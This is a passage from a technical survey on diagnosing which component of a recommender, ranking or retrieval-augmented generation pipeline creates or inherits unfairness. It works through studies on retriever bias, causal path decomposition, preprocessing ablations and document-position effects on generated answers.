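A ranker can compensate for only a limited amount of bias in the retriever. If the job site's retriever kept 20 percent of small employers' vacancies, the ranker could show all of them and small employers would still be behind the large employers' 25 percent. *Query Exposure Prediction for Groups of Documents in Rankings* (2024) describes the same limit in search, where a fair division of exposure may be impossible if the first search finds few relevant documents from a group.

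Wang and Joachims (2022), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Fairness in Two-Stage Recommender Systems*, call such a set of candidates irrecoverably unfair. They add that many fair ranking methods divide exposure in proportion to the candidates they receive and so reproduce the retriever's imbalance even when enough good items remain.

Their remedy is to give each group its own cut-off. The retriever takes the t highest-scoring items from a group, and the company chooses the smallest t that provides a target number of relevant items on average. The scores may be biased, so the method estimates the number of relevant items from past clicks:

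$$\hat{U}(t) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{j=1}^{t} \min\left(\lambda, \frac{1}{p_{ij}}\right) c_{ij}$$

Here m is the number of past requests, c_ij is 1 if the user clicked the group's j-th item in request i, and p_ij is the chance that the user saw it. A click on an item that only one user in five would see counts as five clicks. The cap λ stops a few clicks on rarely seen items from dominating the estimate.

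Wang and Joachims then subtract a margin for error to get a lower bound, and propose two rules for choosing t. Both rules allow a probability α of missing the target.

- The union rule picks the smallest cut-off whose lower bound reaches the target, with the allowed error divided among all the cut-offs under consideration. With α = 0.1 and 49 cut-offs, each bound may fail only about 0.2 percent of the time.
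- The monotone rule allows each bound to fail with the full probability α, but requires the bounds for all larger cut-offs to reach the target too. This works because a longer list never contains fewer relevant items. The rule can choose too small a cut-off only if the bound is wrong at one particular place, just below the smallest cut-off that is truly sufficient.

Either rule meets a group's target with probability at least 1 − α, however biased the scores are. The guarantee assumes that the largest cut-off considered would be sufficient, that users had some chance of seeing every item up to that cut-off, and that the company knows those chances. It applies to one group at a time, so with two groups and α = 0.1, the chance of meeting both targets is at least 80 percent.

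Wang and Joachims tested the rules on a Microsoft dataset of 30,000 search queries with simulated clicks. They treated web pages with no recorded clicks as the disadvantaged group. Across 50 runs, only their two rules consistently found enough relevant pages from both groups. The same estimate without a margin for error usually succeeded but failed more often for the disadvantaged group, especially when clicks were scarce or that group's scores were noisy. The monotone rule needed fewer candidates than the union rule.

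A less accurate model needs a longer list of candidates, which slows the ranker. Wang and Joachims regard this slowdown as an incentive to improve the model for disadvantaged groups. The method does not fully guarantee fairness. Its target is an average over requests, so some users may still get no suitable candidates from a group. The ranker may also place the additional candidates where nobody looks.

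### A bound on fairness to users

Hsu and colleagues consider the users who receive the recommendations. They define the quality of a retriever as the expected total of outcomes, such as clicks and applications, for the best item it retrieves:

$$Q = E\left[\max_{j \text{ retrieved}} \sum_k Y_k^j\right]$$

where Y_k^j is outcome k for item j. Their theorem compares one group of users with a reference population, made up of users whose characteristics are common in both groups. If retrieval quality is higher for the group by more than ε, the theorem states that the group's best achievable usefulness is also higher, by at least

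$$\varepsilon \cdot \min_k \alpha_k^*$$

where α*_k is the weight the group's users give to outcome k. The theorem assumes that everything after the retriever is ideal. The site uses the users' true weights, its predictions match average outcomes, and its collection has enough good items for everyone.

The bound does not hold as stated, because retrieval quality counts all outcomes equally while usefulness weights them. Suppose users give a click a weight of 1 and an application a weight of 5, and the retriever finds one vacancy per user. For the group, that vacancy has a 0.9 chance of a click and no chance of an application. For the reference population, the chances are 0.2 and 0.4. Retrieval quality is 0.9 for the group and 0.6 for the reference population, so according to the bound, the group should be better off by about 0.3. But usefulness is 0.9 for the group and 0.2 + 5 × 0.4 = 2.2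 for the reference population. The proof goes wrong by subtracting one upper limit from another as if both groups reached their limits.

The bound holds if all outcomes have the same weight and quality is defined by the best item's expected outcomes. Even then, it covers only one part of the gap between two groups, and the other parts may offset this one. No ranker can show a user anything better than the best item retrieved, so even without the theorem, an analyst can compare the value of that item across groups, using the users' own weights.

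*CASP* (Chapagain, 2026) proves that a retriever should be chosen by this value, and that choosing by any other score can be arbitrarily bad. In the paper's smallest simulation, choosing the retriever by its own score gave an average reward of 0.21, while judging the whole system gave 0.85.

### Substitution tests

A substitution test replaces a whole stage with an ideal version, as in a simulated repair, or with a random one. If an ideal ranker follows the real retriever, improving the ranker cannot remove any disparity that remains. If the real retriever's candidates are ordered at random, each group's exposure is on average proportional to its share of the candidates, so the test isolates the retriever's imbalance.

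Bower, Lum and colleagues (2022) show in *Random Isn't Always Fair* that random order can increase inequality, although many researchers treat it as the fairest possible ranking. In their example, ten users each get four candidates from ten producers, A to J, and view only the first. The retriever includes J for every user, usually as the least relevant candidate. Ranking by relevance gives each producer one view. Random order gives J an expected 2.5 views and six other producers only 0.75 each.

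This can happen when a retriever fills short lists with popular items. In a simulation where the retriever strongly favoured ten less relevant items out of 1,000, random order gave those ten more than 20 percent of all views. Ranking by relevance offset much of this effect, even though the retriever was just as unequal. An analyst who treated random order as a neutral baseline would see inequality rise under random order and might overlook the retriever as the source.

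*Does Reasoning Make Search More Fair?* (Samuel, Van Durme and Yang, 2026) swaps different components into both stages of a search engine for Wikipedia articles. It combines six rerankers, three of which write out their reasoning before scoring, with four ways of retrieving articles. It also tests a nearly ideal list of 500 articles, built from human judgments of relevance. Its fairness score compares the exposure of different groups of articles with a target, and a perfect match scores 1.

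| Articles supplied to the reranker | Relevance before reranking | Fairness before reranking | Fairness after reranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword search | 0.247 | 0.338 | 0.333–0.338 |
| Keyword search, rewritten queries | 0.540 | 0.336 | 0.337–0.344 |
| Nearly ideal list | 0.886 | 0.352 | 0.345–0.353 |

Relevance varied enormously, but fairness hardly changed whichever stage they replaced. Poor relevance is therefore unlikely to be the main cause of the low fairness scores. The retriever could still be responsible, because the substitute was ideal for relevance and not for fairness. Samuel and colleagues note that a reranker cannot add diversity that is missing from its 500 candidates. Giving the reranker a list with balanced groups would test that explanation.

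The measure may also have hidden real differences, because the overall score combines eight attributes, including gender, occupation and geography, and ten search results can hardly match a target spread over so many combinations. Scores for individual attributes differed much more. With the nearly ideal list, the best score was 0.968 for alphabetical position but only 0.829 for the part of the world an article was about. Samuel and colleagues suggest that the rerankers had little geographic information to use, since articles often don't mention their geography explicitly.

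### What the logs cannot show

Rerunning the ranker on a different retriever's candidates is enough to compute the exposure gap. Any measure that depends on what users wanted also requires data on which candidates users clicked or ignored, and no such data exists for items the old retriever never supplied.

The usual solution is to reweight past outcomes. If the new system would show an item with probability π and the old one showed it with probability μ, each recorded outcome for that item gets the weight π/μ. Chapagain measures how far a new system depends on rarely shown items by its support burden, the average squared weight:

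$$B = E\left[\sum \frac{\pi^2}{\mu}\right]$$

where the sum covers every combination of retriever and item. Suppose the new system would choose equally between two items, one of which the old system showed 1 percent of the time and the other 99 percent. The rare item contributes 0.25/0.01 = 25 to the burden, and the common one about 0.25. For outcomes between 0 and 1, the standard error of the simple reweighted estimate is at most the square root of B/n, where n is the number of requests. With 10,000 requests, this limit is 0.05, compared with 0.01 if the new system behaved exactly like the old one. If the old system never showed an item, μ is zero and the log contains no information about it.

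Chapagain tested this on MovieLens film ratings, with an artificial log and four retrievers. Systems chosen for the highest estimated value put about 65 percent of their recommendations on combinations with no support in the log. Penalising the burden lowered the estimated value from about 0.89 to 0.83 but avoided nearly all such combinations. Two common checks, the effective sample size and the largest weight, did not detect this problem because they use only the items that appear in the log.

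The experiment was about the value of recommendations, not fairness, but missing support is likely to be a bigger problem when diagnosing unfairness. A retriever that discards one group's items also keeps the company from collecting outcomes for them, so the estimated benefit of a repair is least certain for the group the repair is meant to help.

An analyst can find the range of possible answers by assuming first that users wanted none of the missing items and then that they wanted all of them. Baron and colleagues use such bounds to check their estimates, and the bounds are informative because outcomes are missing only for the roughly 3.5 percent of investigations that end in foster care. A retriever that cuts millions of vacancies to a few hundred leaves nearly all the outcomes missing, so the range would be too wide to be useful. The company would instead have to show users a small random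 sample of the items its retriever rejects, perhaps only those just below the cut-off, and record which ones they want.

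## Did a component create the disparity or inherit it?

Suppose a signal's model predicts that 6 percent of users will apply to a large employer's vacancy and 4 percent to a small employer's. The signal may score small employers' vacancies lower because the model makes mistakes, because engineers trained it on skewed data, or because job seekers really apply to those vacancies less often. The gap looks the same in all three cases, but each needs a different repair.

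| Cause of the gap | Recorded rates (large, small) | True rates (large, small) | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model error | 6%, 6% | 6%, 6% | Retrain the model |
| Skewed records | 6%, 4% | 6%, 6% | Count applications properly |
| Real difference | 6%, 4% | 6%, 4% | None in the model |

The records might be skewed because small employers take applications by email, which the site doesn't count. An analyst can detect model error by comparing predictions with the log, but can't use the log to tell skewed records from a real difference, because the model's predictions match the log in both cases.

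Checking whether a component inherited a disparity from its prediction target requires another measure of what that target is meant to represent. *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* (Black, Naidu et al., 2023) describes a health-care algorithm that was meant to find the sickest patients but predicted their costs instead. Researchers compared costs with other measures of illness, such as the number of chronic conditions, and found that costs tracked sickness differently for Black and white patients, so predicting costs more accurately would not have helped.

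### Errors with different remedies

Even model error has several causes. Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, divide a model's error in each group into three parts:

- Bias is the error that comes from a model too simple to fit the group. The remedy is a more flexible model.
- Variance is the error that comes from the accidents of a particular training sample. The remedy is more examples.
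- Noise is the error that even the best possible model would make with the available facts. The remedy is to measure more facts.

The difference in error between two groups is the sum of the differences in these parts. If the groups differ in noise, a model can equalise their errors only by using new information or by making its predictions worse than they need to be.

Bias and noise are hard to estimate separately, but an analyst can train the model on samples of increasing size and fit a curve to the error:

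$$\text{error} = \alpha n^{-\beta} + \delta$$

Here n is the number of examples and δ is the error that would remain with unlimited data. Suppose α is 1, β is 0.5 and δ is 0.10 for both groups. With 10,000 examples from large employers and 100 from small ones, the errors are 0.11 and 0.20, and collecting more examples from small employers would close the gap. If δ were instead 0.15 for small employers, a gap of 0.05 would remain even with 10,000 examples from each group.

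Chen and her co-authors set aside skewed labels. A model can therefore have equal errors in both groups while faithfully predicting the wrong thing.

### Different users or different treatment

For fairness to users, Hsu and colleagues separate differences in who the users are from unequal treatment of comparable users. Let U₁ and U₀ be the usefulness of the recommendations to groups 1 and 0, and let E₁ and E₀ be averages over each group's own members. The gap splits into three terms:

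$$E_1[U_1]-E_0[U_0] = \big(E_1[U_1]-E_S[U_1]\big) + E_S[U_1-U_0] + \big(E_S[U_0]-E_0[U_0]\big)$$

E_S is an average over the "shared space", a reference population made up of the kinds of users found in both groups. If p₁(x) and p₀(x) are the shares of each group with characteristics x, the weight of x in the shared space is proportional to

$$\frac{p_1(x)\,p_0(x)}{p_1(x)+p_0(x)}$$

This is zero if either group has no such users. An invented site with two kinds of job seekers shows how the calculation works.

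| | Construction | Office work |
|---|---|---|
| Share of group 1 | 60% | 40% |
| Share of group 0 | 20% | 80% |
| Weight in the shared space | 36% | 64% |
| Usefulness to group 1 | 10 | 5 |
| Usefulness to group 0 | 8 | 4 |

Average usefulness is 8 for group 1 and 4.8 for group 0, a gap of 3.2. Unequal treatment of comparable users accounts for 1.36 of the gap (the middle term). The outer terms, 1.2 and 0.64, arise because group 1 has more construction workers, whom the site serves better.

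The site may still be to blame for the outer terms. It may serve office workers badly because its retriever finds few good vacancies for them, the case that Hsu and colleagues' retrieval theorem addresses. The middle term also depends on what data the site has about its users. If its records leave out language skills, for example, it may treat two people as comparable when they aren't.

### One set of weights for everyone

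The middle term can be large even if every model is accurate. Suppose group 1 values a click at 3 and an application at 1, while group 0 values a click at 1 and an application at 3. The site can show one of two vacancies.

| Vacancy | Chance of click | Chance of application | Value to group 1 | Value to group 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sounds attractive | 0.6 | 0.1 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Fits the user's background | 0.4 | 0.3 | 1.5 | 1.3 |

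If group 1 is the majority and the site adopts its weights, everyone sees the attractive-sounding vacancy, and the gap is 1.0. With its own weights, group 0 would see the other vacancy and get a value of 1.3. The shared weights therefore account for 0.4 of the gap. The remaining 0.6 would exist even if each group saw its preferred vacancy.

Hsu and colleagues' Theorem 3.1 gives an upper limit for the middle term. Let α_k be the site's weight for outcome k, α*_k(1) and α*_k(0) the two groups' own weights, f_k the prediction and Y_k the actual outcome for the recommended item. The limit is

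$$\sum_k E_S\Big[|\alpha^*_k(1)-\alpha^*_k(0)|\,|Y_k-f_k| + |\alpha_k-\alpha^*_k(0)|\,f_k + |\alpha_k-\alpha^*_k(1)|\,f_k\Big]$$

Better predictions shrink only the part that contains Y_k − f_k. The other two parts measure how far the site's weights are from each group's, and one set of weights can't match both.

An upper limit shows that a gap can arise, but not how large it is. In the example, the two parts that depend on the site's weights add to 1.4 whether the site uses group 1's weights or group 0's. The actual gap is 1.0 with group 1's weights and only 0.2 with group 0's. An analyst who knows the groups' preferences should calculate the gap directly.

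Hsu and colleagues note that companies usually avoid using separate weights for demographic groups because treating users differently by group raises legal concerns. In that case, the repair is to tune the weights that all groups share.

### What a cut-off adds

A decision rule can also create a disparity from accurate scores. Plecko and Bareinboim (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, give the example of a company that used to hire 51 percent of male applicants and 49 percent of female applicants. An accurate model trained on those decisions using only gender scores every man 0.51 and every woman 0.49. If the company then hires everyone who scores at least 0.5, it hires all the men and none of the women. Of the gap of 100 percentage points, 2 come from the past decisions and 98 from the cut-off.

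Their theory assumes the best possible score. A real model can add an error of its own, so the final gap has three parts:

$$D_{\text{decision}} = D_{\text{outcome}} + (D_{\text{score}} - D_{\text{outcome}}) + (D_{\text{decision}} - D_{\text{score}})$$

If the model had scored men 0.55 and women 0.47, 2 points of the gap would be inherited, 6 would come from the model and 92 would come from the cut-off. Sorting can have a similar effect in a ranking. In Singh and Joachims's example, six software applicants had nearly equal relevance but received very unequal exposure once they were ranked.

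Plecko and Bareinboim also examined COMPAS, a set of records on criminal defendants in Florida that includes a company's risk scores. Race had a statistically significant direct effect on the scores but not on reoffending, which suggests that the scoring model created that part of the disparity. A cut-off of 50 percent then added to the differences.

An ordinary prediction model replaces only the process that produces the outcome and takes everything else about people from the real world. *Causal Bias Detection in Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) extends the analysis to generative models, which can replace the other processes too. The paper measures how the disparity changes as the model's versions of these processes replace the real ones.

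### Following a disparity along its paths

An analyst needs a causal theory to tell where an inherited disparity came from. *Explaining Algorithmic Fairness Through Fairness-Aware Causal Path Decomposition* (Pan, Cui and colleagues, 2021) starts with a causal graph, a diagram in which an arrow means that one variable affects another. Its method, FACTS, divides a disparity among the paths that connect group membership to the prediction.

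Suppose large employers pay 2 points more than small ones. At equal pay, their vacancies have 3 more points of past clicks, because the site used to show them nearer the top. Each point of pay adds 0.5 points of past clicks. The signal's score is pay plus twice the past clicks.

| Path | Calculation | Contribution to the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Size → pay → score | 2 × 1 | 2 |
| Size → past clicks → score | 3 × 2 | 6 |
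| Size → pay → past clicks → score | 2 × 0.5 × 2 | 2 |

Splitting the 10-point gap by feature would attribute 2 points to pay and 8 to past clicks. The paths show that 2 of those 8 points also come from pay. If the site corrected past clicks for where it had shown each vacancy, the gap would fall by 6 points.

When the effects don't simply add up, FACTS uses Shapley values with paths as the players. The analyst uses the employer's real size along the paths in a chosen set and a randomly drawn size along all the others. To switch on only the third path, for example, the analyst calculates past clicks from the vacancy's real pay and a random employer size, but uses the pay implied by the random size when calculating the score.

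The result depends on the graph being correct. Suppose pay and past clicks also vary at random around these formulas, each following a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. A graph in which past clicks affect pay would then fit the same data equally well, so such data cannot show which one affects the other. That graph would assign 8 points to the path through past clicks alone, 0.4 to the path through pay alone and 1.6 to the path through both.

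Pan and colleagues also assume that the unexplained variation in each variable is independent of the rest, which rules out many hidden common causes. They further assume faithfulness, which excludes cases where the effects of different paths cancel exactly, making two connected variables look unrelated. If the data don't determine an arrow's direction and this makes the order of the paths ambiguous, the method merges the variables concerned and reports one figure for them. *A review of causality-based fairness machine learning* lists the difficulty of obtaining causal graphs as an obstacle to using such methods in practice.

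FACTS includes paths through a common cause, such as a region that affects both employer size and pay. Older methods follow only arrows leading out of the group variable, so they omit these paths and their path contributions may not add up to the whole disparity. For a neural network trained on the COMPAS data, the sum of the path contributions differed from the actual disparity by 59 percent under an older method and by 6 percent under FACTS.

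On the Adult census data, the path from sex through marital status to predicted income contributed 0.116, about as much as all six reported paths together, because the smaller ones nearly cancelled out. The arrow from sex to marital status probably doesn't describe a cause. The data come from the 1994 census, when every legal marriage had one husband and one wife, so being male can't have made people much more likely to be married. Similarly, the largest path in COMPAS runs from race through age, although race doesn't change anyone's age. In both cases the method may have measured an association accurately, but the association probably comes from how people were selected into the data.

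### Removing one preparation step at a time

Engineers also create disparities before training, when they clean and convert the data. In *Fair Preprocessing*, Biswas and Rajan (2021) tested 69 data-preparation steps in 37 existing machine-learning pipelines that used five public datasets. For each step, they built a second pipeline without it, trained both and compared the predictions. Steps that convert categories into numbers can't be left out, so Biswas and Rajan replaced them with a standard alternative that showed no bias.

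Their measure counts the people in each group whose prediction the step changed from unfavourable to favourable, subtracts those whose prediction it changed the other way, and divides by the size of the group. The step's effect is the difference between the groups' results. In one credit-risk pipeline, a step that selects the most informative features changed the prediction from good to bad credit for 3.6 percent of men and 1.1 percent of women, an effect of 2.5 percentage points in favour of women.

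Several patterns emerged:

- Deleting rows with missing values introduced bias, while filling the gaps with typical values was fairer. Missing values affected 20 percent of the rows in a dataset of *Titanic* passengers.
- New features could have large effects. Extracting titles such as "Mr" and "Mrs" from passengers' names created a large bias between men and women when predicting survival.
- Adding or removing examples to balance the outcomes was the most biased kind of step overall, although engineers sometimes do this to improve fairness.
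- Rescaling numbers was usually harmless, but the same rescaling step favoured opposite groups in two pipelines with different classifiers.

The last result means that a step's effect depends on which classifier it is paired with, so a list of "fair" steps can't replace testing. Biswas and Rajan retrained each pipeline, so their figures include the classifier's response to the change.

The evidence is uneven. The credit pipelines use the German Credit data, and nobody can recover customers' sex from it, so we can learn little about men and women from those results. The *Titanic* data cover only 891 people, and the results varied more between runs than those from the larger datasets. Biswas and Rajan also report that a step's effect sometimes differed from the change in the whole pipeline's gap. The two should be equal under their formulas because both count net changes in the same groups.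 The differences probably come from how they ran or calculated the comparison.

### Why guessing is unreliable

Black and colleagues found that people with some training are bad at guessing the cause, though guessing would take less work. They gave 37 graduate students, all of whom had taken a machine-learning class, a 45-minute lecture on how design choices can cause harm. Teams then chose a field and had 30 minutes to discuss a harm, its likely source and a remedy.

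Many of the answers didn't connect the harm, its cause and the remedy. One team blamed a child-welfare tool's harm to Black communities on the fact that it recorded only three racial categories, though no plausible mechanism links the two. The team proposed choosing the training cases at random. Other teams blamed "biased data" and proposed collecting more data, which is too vague to act on. The students were not experienced practitioners and had little time, but Black and colleagues say the results match their experience of working with developers.

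Experts can also spend a long time searching one part of the pipeline. A civil rights law firm investigating racial disparities in the lending model of Upstart, a consumer finance company, trained models on many combinations of features. It found a less discriminatory model, but Upstart had updated its own before the investigation finished. Black and colleagues think the search might have been faster with tools for locating the source of a disparity across the whole pipeline. Few such tools exist. In their survey of about 300 relevant papers, most of the work was on the modelling step, and they found no tool to help engineers map how filling in missing values or constructing features affects fairness.

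### Should an explained difference be excused?

If small employers' vacancies get fewer applications because they pay less, an operator may argue that their low scores are accurate. This is a good argument, because job seekers benefit from seeing jobs they want, and hiding the difference in pay does nothing to reduce it. The argument also has some support in American law, where the doctrine of business necessity may, according to *Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Offs* (2024), permit a variable that stands in for a protected attribute if a decision-maker can't achieve high enough utility without it.

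The objection is that the explanation may itself depend on something unfair. *Causal foundations of bias, disparity and fairness* (Traag and Waltman, 2022) defines a bias as an unjustified direct effect and treats every outcome further along the causal path as unfair, even if each later step is justified. It cites the US case *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, in which an employer required a high-school diploma. Race affected applicants' chances of having one, and the court ruled that business needs did not justify the requirement. The result was racially unfair even though the employer's rule did not use race.

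Traag and Waltman add that data cannot determine whether an effect is justified, because that is an ethical question. A causal analysis can show how much of a disparity passes through pay, but people have to decide whether pay is an acceptable reason for it.

Treating groups alike also doesn't guarantee equal results. *Yielding Fairness* (2026) writes each group's complaint rate in a ranking system as the product of a part fixed by the group's characteristics and the criteria for complaint, and a treatment rate set by the ranking policy. If two groups have fixed parts of 0.3 and 0.2 and the same treatment rate of 0.5, their complaint rates are 0.15 and 0.10. To equalise them, the policy would have to give the first group two thirds of the second group's treatment rate.

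Someone can accept that a system inherits a difference without accepting that it enlarges it. Plecko and Bareinboim distinguish weak business necessity, under which a decision may reflect a real difference but not enlarge it, from strong business necessity, under which it may do both. In their hiring example, the 2 points in the old decisions would be acceptable under the weak version, but the 98 added by the cut-off would not. The weak version fits the argument from accuracy better, since the cut-off makes the groups look far more different than they are. A ranking has to put some item first, but when scores are nearly equal, the ranking can vary which group gets that place.

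The excuse is weakest when the operator produced the difference. In the example with pay and past clicks, someone who accepts pay as a reason can excuse 4 of the 10 points. The other 6 come from where the site itself previously placed the vacancies.

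## Which component drives unfairness in retrieval-augmented generation and multi-agent systems?

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a retriever finds and ranks documents, and a language model, the generator, writes an answer from them. The user reads the answer and may never see the ranking, so the ranked documents are an intermediate signal and end-to-end fairness is a property of the answers. If a job seeker asks an assistant which local employers are worth applying to, fairness depends on which employers the answer names.

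The exposure gap has to be adapted for this setting. Its formula describes how people's attention declines down a page, but a generator receives every document on the list, so the analyst has to measure how much each position influences the answer. Simulated repairs also take more computation, because the analyst has to rerun the generator after every change to the documents.

### Swapping one part at a time

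*Does RAG Introduce Unfairness in LLMs?* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2024) is an early comparison of the components. Each test question gives a topic and two Wikipedia articles, one about a man and one about a woman, and asks which is relevant. The system can also answer "both", "neither" or that it lacks information. Each version of the test has 4,800 questions, covering 48 topics with 100 pairs of articles each. When both articles are relevant, the disparity is the share of correct answers that name only the woman minus the share that name only the man.

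Some of the systems also have a refiner, which compresses the retrieved text or repeats the search, and a judger, which decides whether to retrieve anything at all. Swapping the retriever had the largest effect. Keyword search favoured women, a small neural retriever was nearly balanced, and a larger version of it favoured men. The larger version also ranked the correct documents about women lower than those about men. Replacing an 8-billion-parameter generator with a 70-billion-parameter one shifted the answers towards men but hardly changed their accuracy. The refiner and the judger made little difference.

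This comparison covers only gender questions with two relevant articles, and the judger has a larger effect in other results from the same paper. When neither article was relevant, a plain RAG system leaned towards women by 0.169, compared with only 0.034 for a system with a judger. In a test with European and non-European articles, the generator alone favoured non-European ones by 0.119, while the plain RAG system favoured European ones by 0.029. FLARE, a system that decides when to retrieve, favoured non-European articles by 0.097, almost as much as the generator alone. A judger affects fairness when the generator behaves differently with documents than without them.

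Wu and colleagues also gave the generator the two correct documents and changed only their order. The answers favoured men by 0.133 when the man's document came first and by 0.009 when the woman's came first, so order alone moved the disparity by 0.124. Averaged over both orders, the answers still favoured men by 0.071, which must come from the generator, the content of the documents or the wording of the questions.

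### A straight line from documents to answers

Kim, Springer and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Bias in RAG*, built many retrievers with different biases to measure how much answers change when the documents change by a given amount. Swapping one retriever for another shows only that retrieval matters. In one task, they asked questions for which either a woman or a man could be a good answer, such as "Who is a famous athlete known for breaking multiple records?" A woman's name scores 1 and a man's −1, and the average score measures how far the answers lean toward women or men. In a second task, the system chooses between a conservative statement (1) and a liberal one (−1).

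The same scale applies to the documents, so one equation can connect the two:

$$R = s \cdot E + L + \epsilon$$

Here R is the lean of the final answers, E is the lean of the documents the retriever ranks first, and L is the generator's lean without documents. The sensitivity s is how much R changes when E changes by 1, and ε is the remainder.

The retriever's main part is an embedder, a neural network that turns texts into lists of numbers so that questions can be matched to documents. Kim and colleagues retrained an embedder to prefer documents about women or documents with conservative views. For each task, they produced 60 versions, selected 20 that covered the full range of leans, and paired these with six generators, making 240 systems across the two tasks. In every case, the lean of the answers rose roughly linearly with the lean of the documents.

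The table gives their political results for four of the generators. The original embedder had a lean of −0.43. The last column is the slope of the line through the two points given in the middle columns, so it is only a rough estimate of s.

| Generator | Lean without documents | Lean with original embedder | Embedder lean that gives neutral answers | Estimated sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
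| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.85 | −0.50 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | −0.81 | −0.47 | 0.04 | 1.00 |
| Mistral 7B | −0.81 | −0.52 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.00 | −0.02 | −0.22 | 0.10 |

For most generators, the embedder that produces neutral answers leans the opposite way from the original embedder. With Mistral, about three quarters of the first-ranked documents on the political questions would have to be conservative. On the gender questions, the original embedder leaned towards men by 0.25, and the Llama models needed one that leaned towards women by 0.32 to 0.38. An audit of the embedder alone would flag these versions as biased, although they make the whole system neutral. Gemma 2 27B is an exception on politics, where its answers were neutral with an embedder that still leaned liberal.

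A small embedder can therefore offset the bias of a generator thousands of times its size. The retraining did little damage to retrieval. On a standard test of whether the first retrieved document is relevant, the retrained embedders that led to gender-neutral answers scored between 0.519 and 0.528, and the original scored 0.526.

The equation is less reliable for estimating how much each component contributes. If E is zero, R should equal the generator's own lean, apart from noise. But at that point the estimated line gives −0.24 for Llama 8B, whose own lean is −0.85, and −0.04 for the 405B model, whose own lean is −0.81. Kim and colleagues attribute such differences to ε, which they describe as noise from factors such as document quality. But the differences are large, and they all go in the same direction for the three generators with a strong lean. Receiving a document, even from a balanced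 set, seems to override much of a generator's own preference. If so, testing a generator without documents overstates its contribution to the system's unfairness.

E also depends on the document collection, because a neutral embedder will mostly find men in a collection that is mostly about men. Kim and colleagues separately varied the balance of a small collection. An embedder that gave neutral answers with a balanced collection still gave neutral answers when the balance changed slightly. However, the linear relationship did not hold for an embedder with a very strong reverse bias. The equation is therefore most reliable for small changes to a system that an analyst has already measured.

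### Several documents at once

Most RAG systems give the generator more than one document. Zhao, Efthymiou and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness-Aware Retrieval Optimization for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, extend the equation by giving each position its own weight:

$$R = \sum_{p=1}^{k} w_p E_p + b$$

E_p is the average lean of the documents in position p, w_p is the influence of that position, and b is the lean that would remain if every position were balanced. Suppose a system uses two documents, with weights of 0.5 and 0.3, and b is −0.2. If 80 percent of the documents in the first position are conservative, E₁ is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. If 40 percent of those in the second position are conservative, E₂ is 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2. The predicted lean is 0.30 − 0.06 − 0.20 = 0.04, which is almost neutral.

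To estimate the weights, Zhao and colleagues control the documents directly, without changing the embedder. They search each group's documents separately, then fill each position from one group or the other with a chosen probability. With two documents, they try six probabilities in each position, for 36 combinations. They try 64 combinations with three documents and 243 with five. For each combination, they run about 200 questions through the system and record the lean of the answers. They then use linear regression to find the weights and b that minimize the total squared prediction error.

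They did this in 24 settings, covering four generators, two topics (politics and gender) and three list lengths. To test the model, they fitted the weights on four fifths of the combinations and predicted the rest. On politics, the model explained between 90 and 99 percent of the variance. It did as well on gender with two documents, but with five documents and Gemma 2 9B it explained only 40 percent. Gemma refused about half of the gender questions when it had five documents, and a refusal counts as zero on the scale, which may explain the poor fit.

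Zhao and colleagues state that the model predicts the output bias in 17 of the 24 settings, but they don't define a successful prediction. The number matches the result of another test in the paper, in which they used the weights to choose relevant documents that should keep the lean of the answers within 0.1 of zero. The measured lean was within that range in 17 settings. This test is harder than predicting held-out combinations, because searching for a predicted lean near zero also tends to find cases where the prediction is wrong.

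In the gender tests with five documents, some weights were negative. If the fourth position has a weight of −0.05, for example, putting more women's biographies there makes the answers name slightly more men, with the other positions unchanged. Negative weights in regressions often come from correlated inputs, but that explanation doesn't apply here because every value in one position occurs with every combination of values in the others. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the negative weights may arise because documents repeat or contradict one another.

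That would violate the model's main assumption, that each document has its own effect regardless of what the others contain. It would also make the weights risky to use, because an algorithm that used the negative weight would put a man's biography in fourth place to help women. With five documents, three of the four generators missed the target range on gender, leaning towards men by 0.13 to 0.25.

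The weights also differ between generators. On politics, Llama and Gemma relied most on the first documents, Mistral on the first and last, and Qwen on all of them about equally. So the same reordering can matter a lot with one generator and very little with another.

### Whose questions get good answers?

Besides giving answers that lean one way, a RAG system might be unfair by giving better answers to questions about some groups than about others. Dehghan and McDonald (2026), in *Who Benefits from RAG?*, tested this with Wikipedia articles about cities, geography and military history. In one task the system writes an article from its title, and in the other it writes a title from the article. Its score, out of 100, measures how closely the wording matches the real text. They divided the articles into four groups by popularity, and did the same for three other attributes, including article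 age.

Dehghan and McDonald conclude that retrieval in most cases widens the gap between the best-served and worst-served popularity groups. For geography articles, with Gemma 2 9B as the generator, the gap was 8.3 points without retrieval and 20.8 with keyword search. But the effect depends heavily on the task. When the systems wrote titles for geography articles, adding a retriever narrowed the gap in 18 of 24 comparisons.

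To look for the cause, they measured three quantities for each group:

- Exposure is the average number of the group's documents among the ten that the generator receives.
- Utility is the improvement in the score when the generator receives one of the group's documents alone, compared with none. A document that makes the answer worse counts as zero.
- Attribution is how many of the group's documents support the final answer, according to a separate language model.

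Exposure describes the retriever, attribution describes the generator, and utility describes how well the two work together. Separating these measures is useful because a group's documents may reach the generator without affecting the answer.

Dehghan and McDonald then correlated each quantity with the groups' scores and found some strongly positive and some strongly negative correlations. They explain the negative ones by noting that the groups on which the generator does worst without retrieved documents have the most room to improve, so even a few documents help them a lot.

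These are correlations, and nobody changed a group's exposure to see whether its score would change. Popular subjects may have both more documents and more predictable articles. Each correlation also uses only four groups, which can be ordered in 24 ways, so two unrelated rankings will match perfectly or be exact opposites about 8 percent of the time. The study averages over three retrievers, but this doesn't add groups. The quantities also count a group's documents across all questions, including questions about other groups.

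Measuring each document's utility separately can miss joint effects, as can repairing one signal at a time. If two documents help only when the generator has both, each gets a utility of zero. An experiment could avoid this problem by replacing some of one group's documents, keeping the rest of the list the same, and comparing the answers.

### Does the trouble start with the search?

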